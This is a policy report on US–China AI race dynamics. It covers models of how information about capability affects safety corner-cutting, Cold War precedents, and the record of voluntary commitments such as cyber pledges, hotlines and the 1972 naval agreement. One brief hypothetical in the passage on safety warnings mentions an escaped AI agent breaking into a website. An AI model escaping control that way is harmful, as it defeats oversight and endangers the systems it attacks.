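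Enmity, $e$, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$. At $e = 0$ the team does not care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have full enmity, their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither team knows any capability, even its own. Both then choose the same safety level $s$, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon$. Winning is worth $s$ and losing is worth nothing, so the cut gains the team $s\varepsilon$. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by $\varepsilon/2$. The gain and loss balance at $s = 0.5$, so the chance of disaster is also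 0.5.

Now suppose that both teams know both capabilities. The weaker team has nothing to lose, so it drops all its precautions and its score equals its capability. The stronger team can stay in front only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. Two random points between 0 and 1 are on average 1/3 apart, so the winner's average safety level is 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 2/3.

Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". However, a government already knows a good deal about its own programme, so it would mainly learn about its rival's through transparency. The effect of transparency should therefore be measured against a race in which each team knows only its own capability. The chance of disaster in that race is also 2/3, so in this example all the extra danger comes from teams learning about their own capability, and learning about their rivals adds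 none.

That average combines two opposite effects of knowing a rival's capability. A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability, so a leader at 0.9 chooses 0.45 whoever it faces, and the chance of disaster is 55 per cent. If the leader knows its rival is at 0.8, it cuts its safety level to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. If it knows its rival is at 0.2, it raises its safety level to 0.7 and the chance falls to 30 per cent.

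Which effect is larger depends on enmity and on how much skill matters. In the table, $\mu$ is the highest capability a team can have. A larger $\mu$ means skill matters more relative to cutting corners. The percentages are the chances of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | $\mu = 1$, $e = 1$ | $\mu = 1$, $e = 0.5$ | $\mu = 2$, $e = 1$ | $\mu = 2$, $e = 0.5$ |
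|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 42% | 42% | 23% |

Knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer in the second column of figures and more dangerous in the last two. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only when it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. Such wins quickly become rare as $\mu$ grows. Close races also become rarer, but more slowly, so when skill matters a lot, the main danger is two strong teams that can see they are nearly equal in capability.

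### How much a small lead is worth

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, but in real research the team that is behind sometimes gets lucky. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and applied it to two states. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the states' scores, the first state wins with probability

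$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-m(k_1 - k_2)\right)}$$

The number $m$ measures how decisive the race is. If two evenly matched states take the same precautions and one then cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 per cent when $m$ is 2, and to 88 per cent when $m$ is 20.

Decisiveness has a large effect on a close race. When two states are exactly level and both know it, these assumptions imply that each will choose a safety level of

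$$s = \frac{2}{me}$$

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With enmity at 0.9, both states take every precaution when $m$ is 2. Their safety level falls to 0.37 when $m$ is 6 and to 0.11 when $m$ is 20, which means an 89 per cent chance of disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9 and $\mu$ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer until decisiveness ($m$) reaches about 6, because the benefit of discovering that a rival is far behind outweighs the danger of discovering that it is close.

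Nobody has measured $m$ for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in a new field and high when researchers are improving something that already works. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long the work would take, and it soon spent heavily to finish first. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues thought that hype about language models might make states race unnecessarily, since experts expected human-level AI to be decades away. AI has advanced much faster than that, so by their reasoning the race now looks more decisive, and openness about capability looks riskier than it did in 2023. But rivals can copy each other's methods, which makes a small lead worth less.

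A wide gap may not be safe either. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk between bitter enemies. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to control it, and finds that a laggard waits until it has caught up if it is weak or only moderately hostile. If the United States and China were bitter enemies, proof that one was far ahead might not calm the other.

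Knowing the size of the gap could also help the two sides make a deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader needs some idea of what the laggard can do before it can judge what to offer.

### When the other side can respond

In the models so far, each state chooses its precautions once. In a longer race, a state that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the prospect of that response may deter the rival from speeding up.

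*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed $g$, slower than the firms can go. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. They can avoid it by keeping pace with safety research, each knowing that if it races, the other will too. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China.

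If each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay $L$, a firm that breaks away gains a hidden lead of $L(1 - g)$. With safety research moving at half of full speed, a six-month delay is worth three months of full-speed work. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, $\beta$ the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and $\lambda$ the danger of being ahead of safety, here taken as constant. There are three cases:

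- If $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha - \beta)$, the firms cannot sustain restraint, however quickly each sees what the other does.
- If $\lambda$ is between that value and $(1-g)\alpha$, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough.
- If $\lambda \ge (1-g)\alpha$, they can sustain it whatever the delay.

With $g = 0.5$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, the longest delay that still allows restraint is about seven times as long at $\lambda = 0.9$ as at $\lambda = 0.6$. So faster information matters most when both sides see a serious danger but still have something to gain by cheating.

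This is the strongest theoretical argument for transparency about capability, and it depends on developers showing rivals their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit themselves to this by admitting outside evaluators. But even in the middle case, transparency makes restraint possible without ensuring it. Both firms could still race, and they would need some way to agree on which outcome to expect.

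### Safety practice, intent and accidents

Most race models deal with information about capability, meaning what a rival's AI can do or how far its research has progressed. A state might also disclose its safety practices, its intentions or its accidents, and each could affect the race differently.

Information about safety practice covers how carefully a rival tests its systems and what precautions it takes. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, teams can't observe how careful their rivals are and must infer it from what they know about capability. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested people in a race where they could see how careful their rival was. In each round, paired players chose between Safe development, worth one step, and Unsafe development, worth one and a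 half steps and a larger immediate payment. Each Unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

The experimenters had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. They then looked for other patterns among 338 participants and found that a player's choice depended strongly on what the opponent had just done. For someone who was level in the race and had just played Safe, seeing the opponent play Unsafe raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by 80 to 90 per cent. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

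This suggests that careful rivals could reassure each other by showing their precautions, while a rival that revealed how few it takes might make the other side careless too. The experiment did not test transparency itself, because every player saw the opponent's moves. It also put only the risk-taker in danger, whereas an AI disaster could harm both countries.

Information about intent is useful only if others believe it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that would each stop if the other did, but suspect the other may never stop. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes, and when it is high, two reasonable firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible and faster monitoring has a mixed effect. Each firm would prefer to stop second, and faster monitoring makes waiting more attractive because proof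 that the other has stopped arrives sooner. Faster monitoring can therefore rule out an outcome in which both firms stop at once. A further improvement restores that outcome, because each firm then knows that the other will see it stop and respond quickly.

This is a problem for governments that want to begin with modest transparency. Satellites that show whether a data centre is busy, for example, might encourage each side to wait for the other to stop, while continuous monitoring would let both stop together. This result depends on the stop being permanent, because a state that could easily restart its programme would lose less by stopping first.

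News of an accident or a dangerous discovery gives a rival a reason for caution, but it can also reveal progress. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Mythos had found serious flaws in widely used software, so that defenders could repair them. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) uses this case to introduce a model in which laboratories can publish verified evidence of a danger. Defenders act on the warning, but a competitor may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

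In Ding's numerical example, a reward for publishing warnings leads the competitor to speed up after about 61 per cent of them, but the warnings still reduce the chance of an accident by 0.024 percentage points. Roughly doubling the reward produces more warnings, but the competitor speeds up after every one, and the chance of an accident rises by 0.077 points. If the smaller reward also covers confidential reports to defenders, the competitor speeds up after only about 8 per cent of public warnings, and the chance of an accident falls by 0.16 points. When laboratories receive no reward and warn only to avoid a shared accident, their warnings always reduce the risk, because they would otherwise have no reason to give them.

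No one can tell from the public record whether the Mythos announcement changed anyone's plans, so Ding does not claim that it did. Better evidence that news of progress can set off a race comes from OpenAI, which says it began a targeted effort on Navier–Stokes, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

A state often cannot keep a confidential report from its rival, because the rival is the one that needs the warning. Beijing can use a notice about an escaped agent to protect a website, but the break-in also shows what the agent can do. The warning would be most likely to speed up China's own work if the agent had done something Chinese experts thought impossible.

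### Bombers, missiles and Sputnik

At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same few heavy bombers past the crowd more than once. American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of them by the end of the decade, and Congress voted more money for bombers than President Dwight Eisenhower had requested. From July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields and found far fewer bombers than the forecasts implied. The photographs helped Eisenhower resist demands for a larger build-up, but he could not use them to reassure the public because he kept the flights secret.

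Fear of a missile gap followed. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated in 1957 that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. In 1961, after American satellites had begun photographing Soviet territory, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles, compared with 40 American ones.

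Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous build-up by credibly revealing its true strength. But the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning how strong the Soviet Union really was. Some were already on order by then, and accurate information in 1957 might have done more to limit the build-up. By 1961 the programme also had support in the armed forces, in Congress and among manufacturers, and this support did not depend on the original estimate.

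Revealing the true missile balance may also have encouraged the weaker side to take risks. In October 1961 the US government announced that it was far ahead of the Soviet Union. A year later it discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, which many historians think Khrushchev sent partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. Greater openness would also have exposed the four Soviet long-range missiles to a first strike.

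Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to look into the possibility of an atomic bomb, later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet the Manhattan Project continued to take risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

Sputnik sped up the space race, whereas supporters of transparency hope that openness will slow such races. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, in full view of the world. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and had not hurried its own satellite programme. It then made the programme a priority and put a satellite into orbit less than four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

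These cases fit the prediction by Emery-Xu and colleagues that visible progress speeds up a close race, but the team chose them to illustrate its model. South Africa's neighbours could hardly have raced it to a bomb in any case. The missile gap was a contest over the number of weapons, while the model is about cutting corners on safety to finish a new technology. The bomber and missile gaps show most clearly that accurate information helps a leader who already wants restraint, particularly before the government signs the contracts.

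### What would settle the question

The models leave out several things that could change their results. When Armstrong and colleagues or Emery-Xu and colleagues make capability public, every team sees its rivals' true capability, but a real government has to judge whether a rival is exaggerating, as Khrushchev did, or hiding something. The models also give each side a fixed capability. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which players often stole AI models or research secrets, and the victims sometimes found out only near the end. If disclosure helped a rival steal technology, it could close the gap in capability that it revealed. The models also don't allow for disagreements between ministries and companies within a country, although such disagreements affected how the United States used what it knew about Soviet bombers and missiles.

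Experimenters could test the central prediction fairly cheaply by running a race like that of Fernández Domingos and Han, but deciding at random whether each player sees the opponent's position, the opponent's precautions, both or neither. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, showing positions should make players less careful when nearly level and more careful when far apart. Varying how much luck affects the result would test their claim about decisiveness. Officials and engineers might behave differently from ordinary participants, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with them.

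Evidence from real AI companies would be harder to collect. Ding recommends comparing companies' public warnings with an outside evaluator's confidential record of every dangerous finding, to show which findings companies keep quiet. Researchers would also need to know what competitors had planned before each warning, because a training run that starts a week later may have been planned months earlier.

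The best evidence of how governments react would be dated records of what leaders believed about a rival and what they ordered before and after learning more. Historians have such records for parts of the Cold War, but the US and Chinese governments will probably keep theirs on AI secret for decades. For now, the evidence better supports disclosing precautions and accidents than disclosing capabilities. The case for disclosing capabilities is strongest when each side can see a change quickly and has agreed how it will respond.

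## Do states keep voluntary commitments?

An agreed response helps only if both governments still carry it out once it becomes inconvenient, and keeping a promise that requires no sacrifice is poor evidence that they will.

Six past commitments offer a better test, because in each some state had a reason to cheat, stay silent or lie. They differ in legal force. The US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea is binding, but no court or inspector enforces it, so it has lasted only because both navies kept wanting it. In each case it matters what the state gave up, who could have caught it cheating, and whether its behaviour would have changed anyway.

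### A pledge not to steal for companies

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets meant to give companies a competitive advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, so a Chinese hacker could still copy the plans of an American fighter aircraft for the Chinese air force, but not the design of a solar panel for a manufacturer. The two governments arranged regular talks on cybercrime but appointed nobody to check compliance. Victims and the security companies they hired had to find the intruders, identify their employer and work out why the employer wanted the files.

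The best-known public count comes from FireEye, a US security company that investigated break-ins for its clients. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), it examined 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served the Chinese state, and found them active in about 60 networks in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. Between the pledge and June 2016, it saw only 13 of the groups repeatedly break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

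Those figures alone do not show that the pledge worked, because the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and also occurred in 25 other countries. FireEye pointed to several other causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under central control. Security companies had published details of Chinese operations. The US government had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014 and was threatening sanctions in the summer of 2015.

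FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected. It noticed that the intrusions that continued were more selective, and later US indictments increasingly named hackers working for the Ministry of State Security instead of the army. If more careful hackers had taken over the work, some of the recorded fall came from intrusions that FireEye missed.

The sanctions threat and the pledge can both be part of the explanation. The threat gave Xi a reason to rein in commercial theft, and the pledge let him do so without appearing to give in. That would make the pledge part of a bargain, which should weaken when the pressure behind it changes.

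In November 2017, US prosecutors charged three men at a Chinese security firm with stealing from companies including Siemens. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two more men, whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security, with a long hacking campaign against firms that run other companies' computer systems. American officials said this broke the agreement. China denied it and accused the United States of fabricating the case. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less to gain from American goodwill.

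The record suggests that China's behavior changed only partly and temporarily. Thefts fell for a year or two, which benefited the companies that were spared. But the pledge required more change from China than from the United States, which said it already did not steal secrets for its companies, and it lasted about as long as China had a separate reason to keep it.

### Attacks on power grids and hospitals

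On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to follow the UN's eleven cyber norms, including one against damaging critical infrastructure. The same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. A second attack blacked out part of Kyiv a year later. Ukraine quickly blamed Russia for the first attack, but the United States charged no one over it until October 2020, when it indicted six Russian military intelligence officers. Russia denied involvement.

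The same indictment covered NotPetya, a destructive program hidden in an update to Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017. It hit Ukrainian banks, energy companies and the radiation monitors at Chernobyl, then spread to firms around the world, including the shipping company Maersk and companies in Russia. The White House put the damage above $10 billion. Britain, the United States and several allies blamed the Russian military in February 2018, an accusation the Kremlin called groundless. Since the norm covers intentional damage, Russia could argue that it did not apply to Maersk even if Russian officers had written the program, but the damage inside Ukraine is much harder to excuse.

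More recent cases follow a similar pattern of damage, accusation and denial. In December 2025 attackers damaged equipment at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms, without causing power cuts, and tried to wipe computers at a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The security company ESET linked the attack to Russian military intelligence, while Poland's response team saw signs of a group that Western governments tie to a different Russian service, the FSB. Russia denies carrying out such attacks. Investigators can agree on the country but disagree on the agency, which gives an accused government something to dispute.

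The United States has also given others reason to doubt its restraint. When American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Trump said that the lights of Caracas were largely off because of "a certain expertise that we have". Many people took this as a hint that US hackers had attacked the grid.

Volt Typhoon is a different kind of case because the intruders did no known damage to the American infrastructure they entered, and the norm does not clearly forbid gaining access. Chinese agencies have said the United States fabricated the campaign. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to US support for Taiwan. If so, Beijing used the access as a warning while denying it in public.

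Albania's experience shows that even a heavy penalty may achieve little. In September 2022 it broke off diplomatic relations with Iran over a cyber attack on its government services, which Iran denied carrying out. Few small states can impose a heavier penalty. Yet in July 2026 Albania told the UN that it still faced persistent malicious activity against its critical infrastructure, according to the meeting transcript.

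No one is responsible for checking whether states follow the norm. ICT4Peace, a foundation that takes part in the UN talks, has proposed that states review each other's foreign cyber operations, which would require them to acknowledge conducting such operations. Governments can already fill in a UN survey on how they carry out the norms and publish their answers. Pleil (2025) found in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* that only the Czech Republic had published its answers, though Canada has since done so too. Such answers can show that a country has a cyber strategy or an emergency response team, but governments are unlikely to use them to disclose an attack on another country's power grid.

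The norm clearly did not protect Ukraine. It is harder to say whether it has restrained governments elsewhere, because an attack that a government decides against leaves no trace. Cyber attacks that cut off electricity remain rare outside Ukraine. Fear of retaliation, the difficulty of such attacks, or a preference for keeping access in reserve could explain that. The norm may also have contributed, but nothing in the public record shows how much.

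### A directory of people to call

The UN's directory of contacts for cyber incidents requires less of governments than the infrastructure norm does. Each state names its contacts, usually one diplomat and one technical expert. Under the agreed procedure, the caller describes the incident, asks for information, says how urgent it is and suggests a channel for further talks. The recipient answers at once or says when an answer will come.

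States promise to name a contact and to make sure that person replies. They have done fairly well at the first. When the directory opened in May 2024, 92 states had named contacts (Dominioni, *Confidence-building measures*, 2026). The number reached 116 by February 2025 and passed 120 that October (Digital Watch, *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, 2025). In July 2026 Russia, which had proposed the directory, put it at 125 of the UN's 193 members. Growth has slowed, from 24 new states in the first nine months to nine in the next seventeen.

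The UN disarmament office emails all the contacts every six months, without warning, to see whether they reply. They have 48 hours to confirm receipt, although Dominioni says the deadline in the first test, in June 2024, was 24 hours. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) contains the office's report on the second test, held on 10 December 2024.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Contacts emailed** | 281 | |
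| Replied within 48 hours | 179 | 64% |
| Replied late | 22 | 8% |
| Did not reply | 67 | 24% |
| **States in the directory** | 112 | |
| Every contact replied | 46 | 41% |
| Some contacts replied | 46 | 41% |
| No contact replied | 20 | 18% |

The office did not account for the remaining 13 contacts. It apologised for choosing a date so close to Christmas, though a real attack might well come in the same week. Pleil gives a combined response rate of 60 to 70 per cent for the two 2024 tests.

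About 65 per cent of UN members have joined the directory, and in the December test about 82 per cent of participating states had at least one contact who replied. If those rates still hold, a government that wrote to a randomly chosen UN member would get an answer from a listed contact about 53 per cent of the time. The answer might take two days or longer and would only confirm receipt, though officials may respond faster to a real emergency than to a test.

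In March 2025 the UN ran its first exercise, in which each participant joined a three-hour online session and exchanged messages about an invented incident. The organisers held four sessions to suit different time zones and invited states that had not yet named anyone to the directory. They lacked the money and staff to run the exercise in languages other than English, which made it easier for some countries than for others. Canada has backed a second exercise for autumn 2026. States have still not agreed on a standard form for messages. Russia wants the form to include precise technical data, Thailand wants boxes for urgency and confidentiality, and Singapore would let states use the directory flexibly before settling on templates.

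### Too many channels and too few officials

Several delegations at the July 2026 meeting complained about how the directory works in practice, according to the United Nations transcript. Vanuatu listed the channels it already has to staff: the directory, a round-the-clock network under the new cybercrime convention, direct links between emergency response teams, and regional arrangements. The same few officials often run all of them. Vanuatu wanted clear guidance on which channel to use for which purpose, and said that confidence depends on "the certainty of what happens when one is used". Kiribati added that in a small administration every incoming message takes time from the people who defend its networks.

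Richer countries also worry about duplication. The EU (2026) called the directory useful "when other means are lacking" and did not want it to replace contacts that already work. The directory adds little for France and Germany, which can reach each other through several other channels. It matters more between countries without such contacts, and these countries often distrust each other.

That distrust already shows in the way states use it. Germany said that another state kept sending it the same request, even after German officials had answered and recommended bringing in a second authority. Russia complained that some states, especially those that accuse other countries of cyber attacks, ignored its requests for political reasons. Germany did not name the sender, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two complaints concern the same messages. PIR Center's *Russia’s Cyber Diplomacy* recounts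 a similar Russian complaint from June 2021, when Vladimir Putin said after meeting President Joe Biden that Russia had answered every American request about cyber incidents while the United States had ignored all of Russia's.

A state can therefore formally meet the commitment while defeating its purpose. It can send requests to create a record of the other side's silence, or answer every request without helping. Britain said a government might reasonably decide not to use the directory if it was clearly facing a deliberate state campaign. That is sensible, but it leaves the directory mainly for accidents, crime and cases where nobody yet knows who is responsible.

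No delegation in the July debate described a crisis that the directory had helped to calm, though South Africa invited such examples. Tonga described the attack on its health system, but credited relationships it had built with its partners beforehand. Two of those partners, Australia and New Zealand, later joined Tonga in publicly naming the culprit. The Dominican Republic likewise said that direct cooperation between technical teams had mattered most in a ransomware crisis in its region. It regards confidence-building measures as preventive tools that may not work in real time.

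The Dominican Republic also asked the UN to share response rates, because they would show how committed each participant was. Russia, which agrees with Western delegations on little else in this forum, wants states to learn the test results so that they can remove what it called dead contacts. At present, when a state's contacts do not answer, the disarmament office writes privately to its diplomatic mission. This spares governments embarrassment, but it also lets a country join the directory and never reply without harming its reputation.

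### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have had a telephone line between their presidents since 1998. On 7 May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, killing three people. President Bill Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin to say the bombing was a mistake, but Jiang did not take a call from him for a week.

In April 2001 a US surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the island, where China held them for eleven days. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent the first hours trying to find a Chinese official who would speak to him. The two militaries agreed to open their own phone line in 2008, but it required 48 hours' notice. Had it existed in 2001, a call would have come only after the crew had spent two days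 in Chinese custody.

The United States and China had a defence line, but China still refused to talk in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his counterpart, and China refused, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Agreeing to install a telephone does not oblige a state to take a particular call, so these unanswered calls are not simply broken promises. The silence has several possible explanations. Chinese officials may have no authority to speak until the party leadership has settled its position, which can take days. Refusing a call is also an easy way to show anger. And some Chinese strategists think that reliable crisis lines would make American forces bolder near China's coast, as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver.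 A faster connection might help with the first of these problems, but not with the other two.

We also can't tell from the famous failures how often crisis lines work. General Milley's two calls to his Chinese counterpart, in October 2020 and January 2021, both got through. The public learned of them only because journalists later reported them, and other successful calls may have remained unknown. However, the famous failures all came at the kind of moment crisis lines exist for, just after a death or a public humiliation, when a leader had the most to lose at home by appearing friendly.

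The hotline between Washington and Moscow has a better record. Operators on each side send test messages around the clock, so they would notice a fault within hours. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967 the two governments exchanged about 20 messages. In one, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were on their way to help the USS Liberty, an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked. He wanted to make sure Soviet commanders did not mistake the aircraft's purpose. Constant testing kept the equipment ready, but both leaders also wanted to stay out of the war, and each expected the other to answer.

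### Why two navies kept talking

In the 1960s Soviet and American warships often harassed each other. In 1967 the US destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The following year a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier and then crashed into the sea, killing the bomber's crew. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of ships in formation, to signal their intentions, and not to aim guns or missiles at each other's ships in mock attacks. It did not limit how many ships either side could build or where those ships could sail.

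Checking compliance was easy. A captain whose ship nearly collided with another knew it at once, and could identify the other ship's flag and take photographs. The navies exchanged complaints through their attachés and reviewed them at annual meetings. In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), Sean Lynn-Jones found that serious incidents had become less frequent, though navies do not publish complete records.

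The naval agreement did not end dangerous behaviour. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union. The two governments disagreed about whether foreign warships had a right to pass through those waters, a question the agreement had not settled. They resolved it separately the following year by publishing a shared interpretation of the law. The agreement survived that episode, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the end of the Soviet Union.

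Several things helped the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement last. Naval officers ran it and kept it separate from wider politics. Both navies had expensive ships and trained crews to lose. By 1972 the Soviet fleet was operating far from home, so it wanted the same freedom of the seas as the American fleet. The negotiators also refused to set a fixed minimum distance between ships, which would have led to repeated arguments about measurement.

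Détente, the easing of US–Soviet tension in the early 1970s, could also explain the early improvement, but not why the agreement lasted through the much worse relations of the early 1980s. A stronger objection is that the rules required each navy to give up very little. Admirals stopped stunts that endangered their own crews and kept every mission they considered important.

Dangerous encounters have continued under the 1998 US–China agreement on safety at sea. In 2022, China called off the agreement's regular meetings after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The Soviet Union accepted that American warships could sail near its fleet on the high seas, but China objects to much of the American surveillance off its coast, even when the pilots behave safely. Both navies would like to avoid a collision, but the United States wants the encounters to become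 routine and China does not. Risky manoeuvres are one way for China to discourage the surveillance.

### Declarations about biology

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and in 1991 they expanded what they report. The reports are due by 15 April and cover subjects including high-security laboratories, research on defence against biological weapons, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. Members regard reporting as a political commitment. No inspector checks the reports, and a state that doesn't submit one faces no penalty.

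For most of the scheme's history, fewer than half of the members filed in a typical year. In recent years the figure has risen to slightly more than half of a membership that is now close to 190. Much of the failure to file is probably harmless. A small country with no relevant laboratories may see little reason for an official to spend days on forms reporting that it has none. The major powers generally do file, so the number of returns mainly measures administrative effort.

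The accuracy of the returns is a more serious problem. The Soviet Union submitted them from 1987 while running the largest secret biological weapons programme in history. In 1992 Russia admitted to an offensive programme, but Western governments thought the account incomplete, and the United States has continued to accuse Russia of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, which Russia denies. American returns have had gaps as well. In 2001 The New York Times revealed secret US projects, including a small germ factory built in Nevada from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. Washington said the work was defensive and therefore legal. Critics replied that a foreign government that discovered the work might have thought otherwise, and that the United States should have declared it.

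The returns are narrow and routine, and everybody can see who has not filed, but members cannot tell whether a return is true. A government hiding a weapons programme has good reason to file on time, because a missing return would attract attention, so a high filing rate could coexist with serious cheating.

### What the better cases share

Writers on these agreements often recommend that they be narrow in scope, be used routinely, make breaches easy to see and benefit all parties equally. The table applies those tests to the six cases, though some of the entries are matters of judgement.

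| Commitment | Narrow scope | Routine use | Visible breaches | Equal benefit | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 pledge on commercial theft | Yes | Some, through talks | Often only years later | No; it asked more of China | Thefts fell for a time, mostly for other reasons |
| Norm on critical infrastructure | No | No | Damage yes, culprit slowly | Doubtful | Several serious breaches alleged |
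| UN contact directory | Yes | Tests twice a year | Only to the UN and the state concerned | Least for states with other channels | Good on joining, patchy on replying |
| US–China hotlines | Yes | Little | To the caller, at once | No; Washington wanted them more | Failed in several crises |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly kept for decades |
| Biological weapons returns | Fairly | Yearly | Missing returns yes, false ones no | Doubtful | About half file; some returns were false |

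Only the naval agreement passes all four tests, and it has the best record. Narrow scope alone is not enough, because the hotlines have it too. Routine use is not enough either, since the biological returns fall due every year and American and Chinese officers met regularly for more than two decades. Visible breaches and equal benefit seem to matter more. When China left calls unanswered, Washington could see the breach, but this made no difference because Beijing did not want the call.

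That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Four features that can each be present or absent make sixteen combinations, and there are only six cases. The table also leaves out other things that favored the one clear success, such as the physical danger a collision poses to the people who might cause it. "Equal benefit" is especially hard to judge, because an analyst who knows that an agreement lasted will tend to conclude that both sides benefited from it.

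The six cases are also not a random sample. People cite the 1972 agreement because it worked and the hotlines because they failed, and forgotten agreements, whether they worked or not, are missing. The cases can show that states sometimes keep voluntary commitments for a long time and that a signature alone does not make them do so, but they do not give a compliance rate that a government could apply to a new promise about AI.

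### What evidence would settle it

Researchers could begin by listing all commitments between rivals on military and cyber matters, working from the texts before anyone looks at what happened next. One team could rate each commitment for scope, routine use, visibility and benefit, and another could judge whether states kept it without seeing those ratings. The list would have to be long, because if states kept 80 per cent of commitments with a particular feature and 50 per cent of those without it, researchers would need about 40 of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

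Researchers would also need to compare behaviour that a promise covers with similar behaviour that it allows. Suppose that after a pledge like the one of 2015, break-ins for commercial purposes fall from 40 a month to 10, while break-ins for political purposes fall from 40 to 16. If commercial break-ins would otherwise have fallen as much as political ones, the pledge accounts for about 6 of the 30 fewer commercial break-ins a month, and something else accounts for the other 24. FireEye's published totals do not separate the two kinds of break-in, so they cannot be used for this calculation. Security companies might have the records to attempt it.

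The UN could publish each state's response rate for the contact directory, the number of real requests, the time each took to get a useful answer, and whether the sender considered the matter closed, while leaving out the content of the messages. Historians studying the hotlines would need a log of every attempted call, including routine ones. The United States could release its side of the older records without China's consent. Its logs would show how often a call went unanswered on an ordinary day, a figure missing from accounts of 1999 and 2001.

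## Can the United States and China cooperate on AI risk while they compete?

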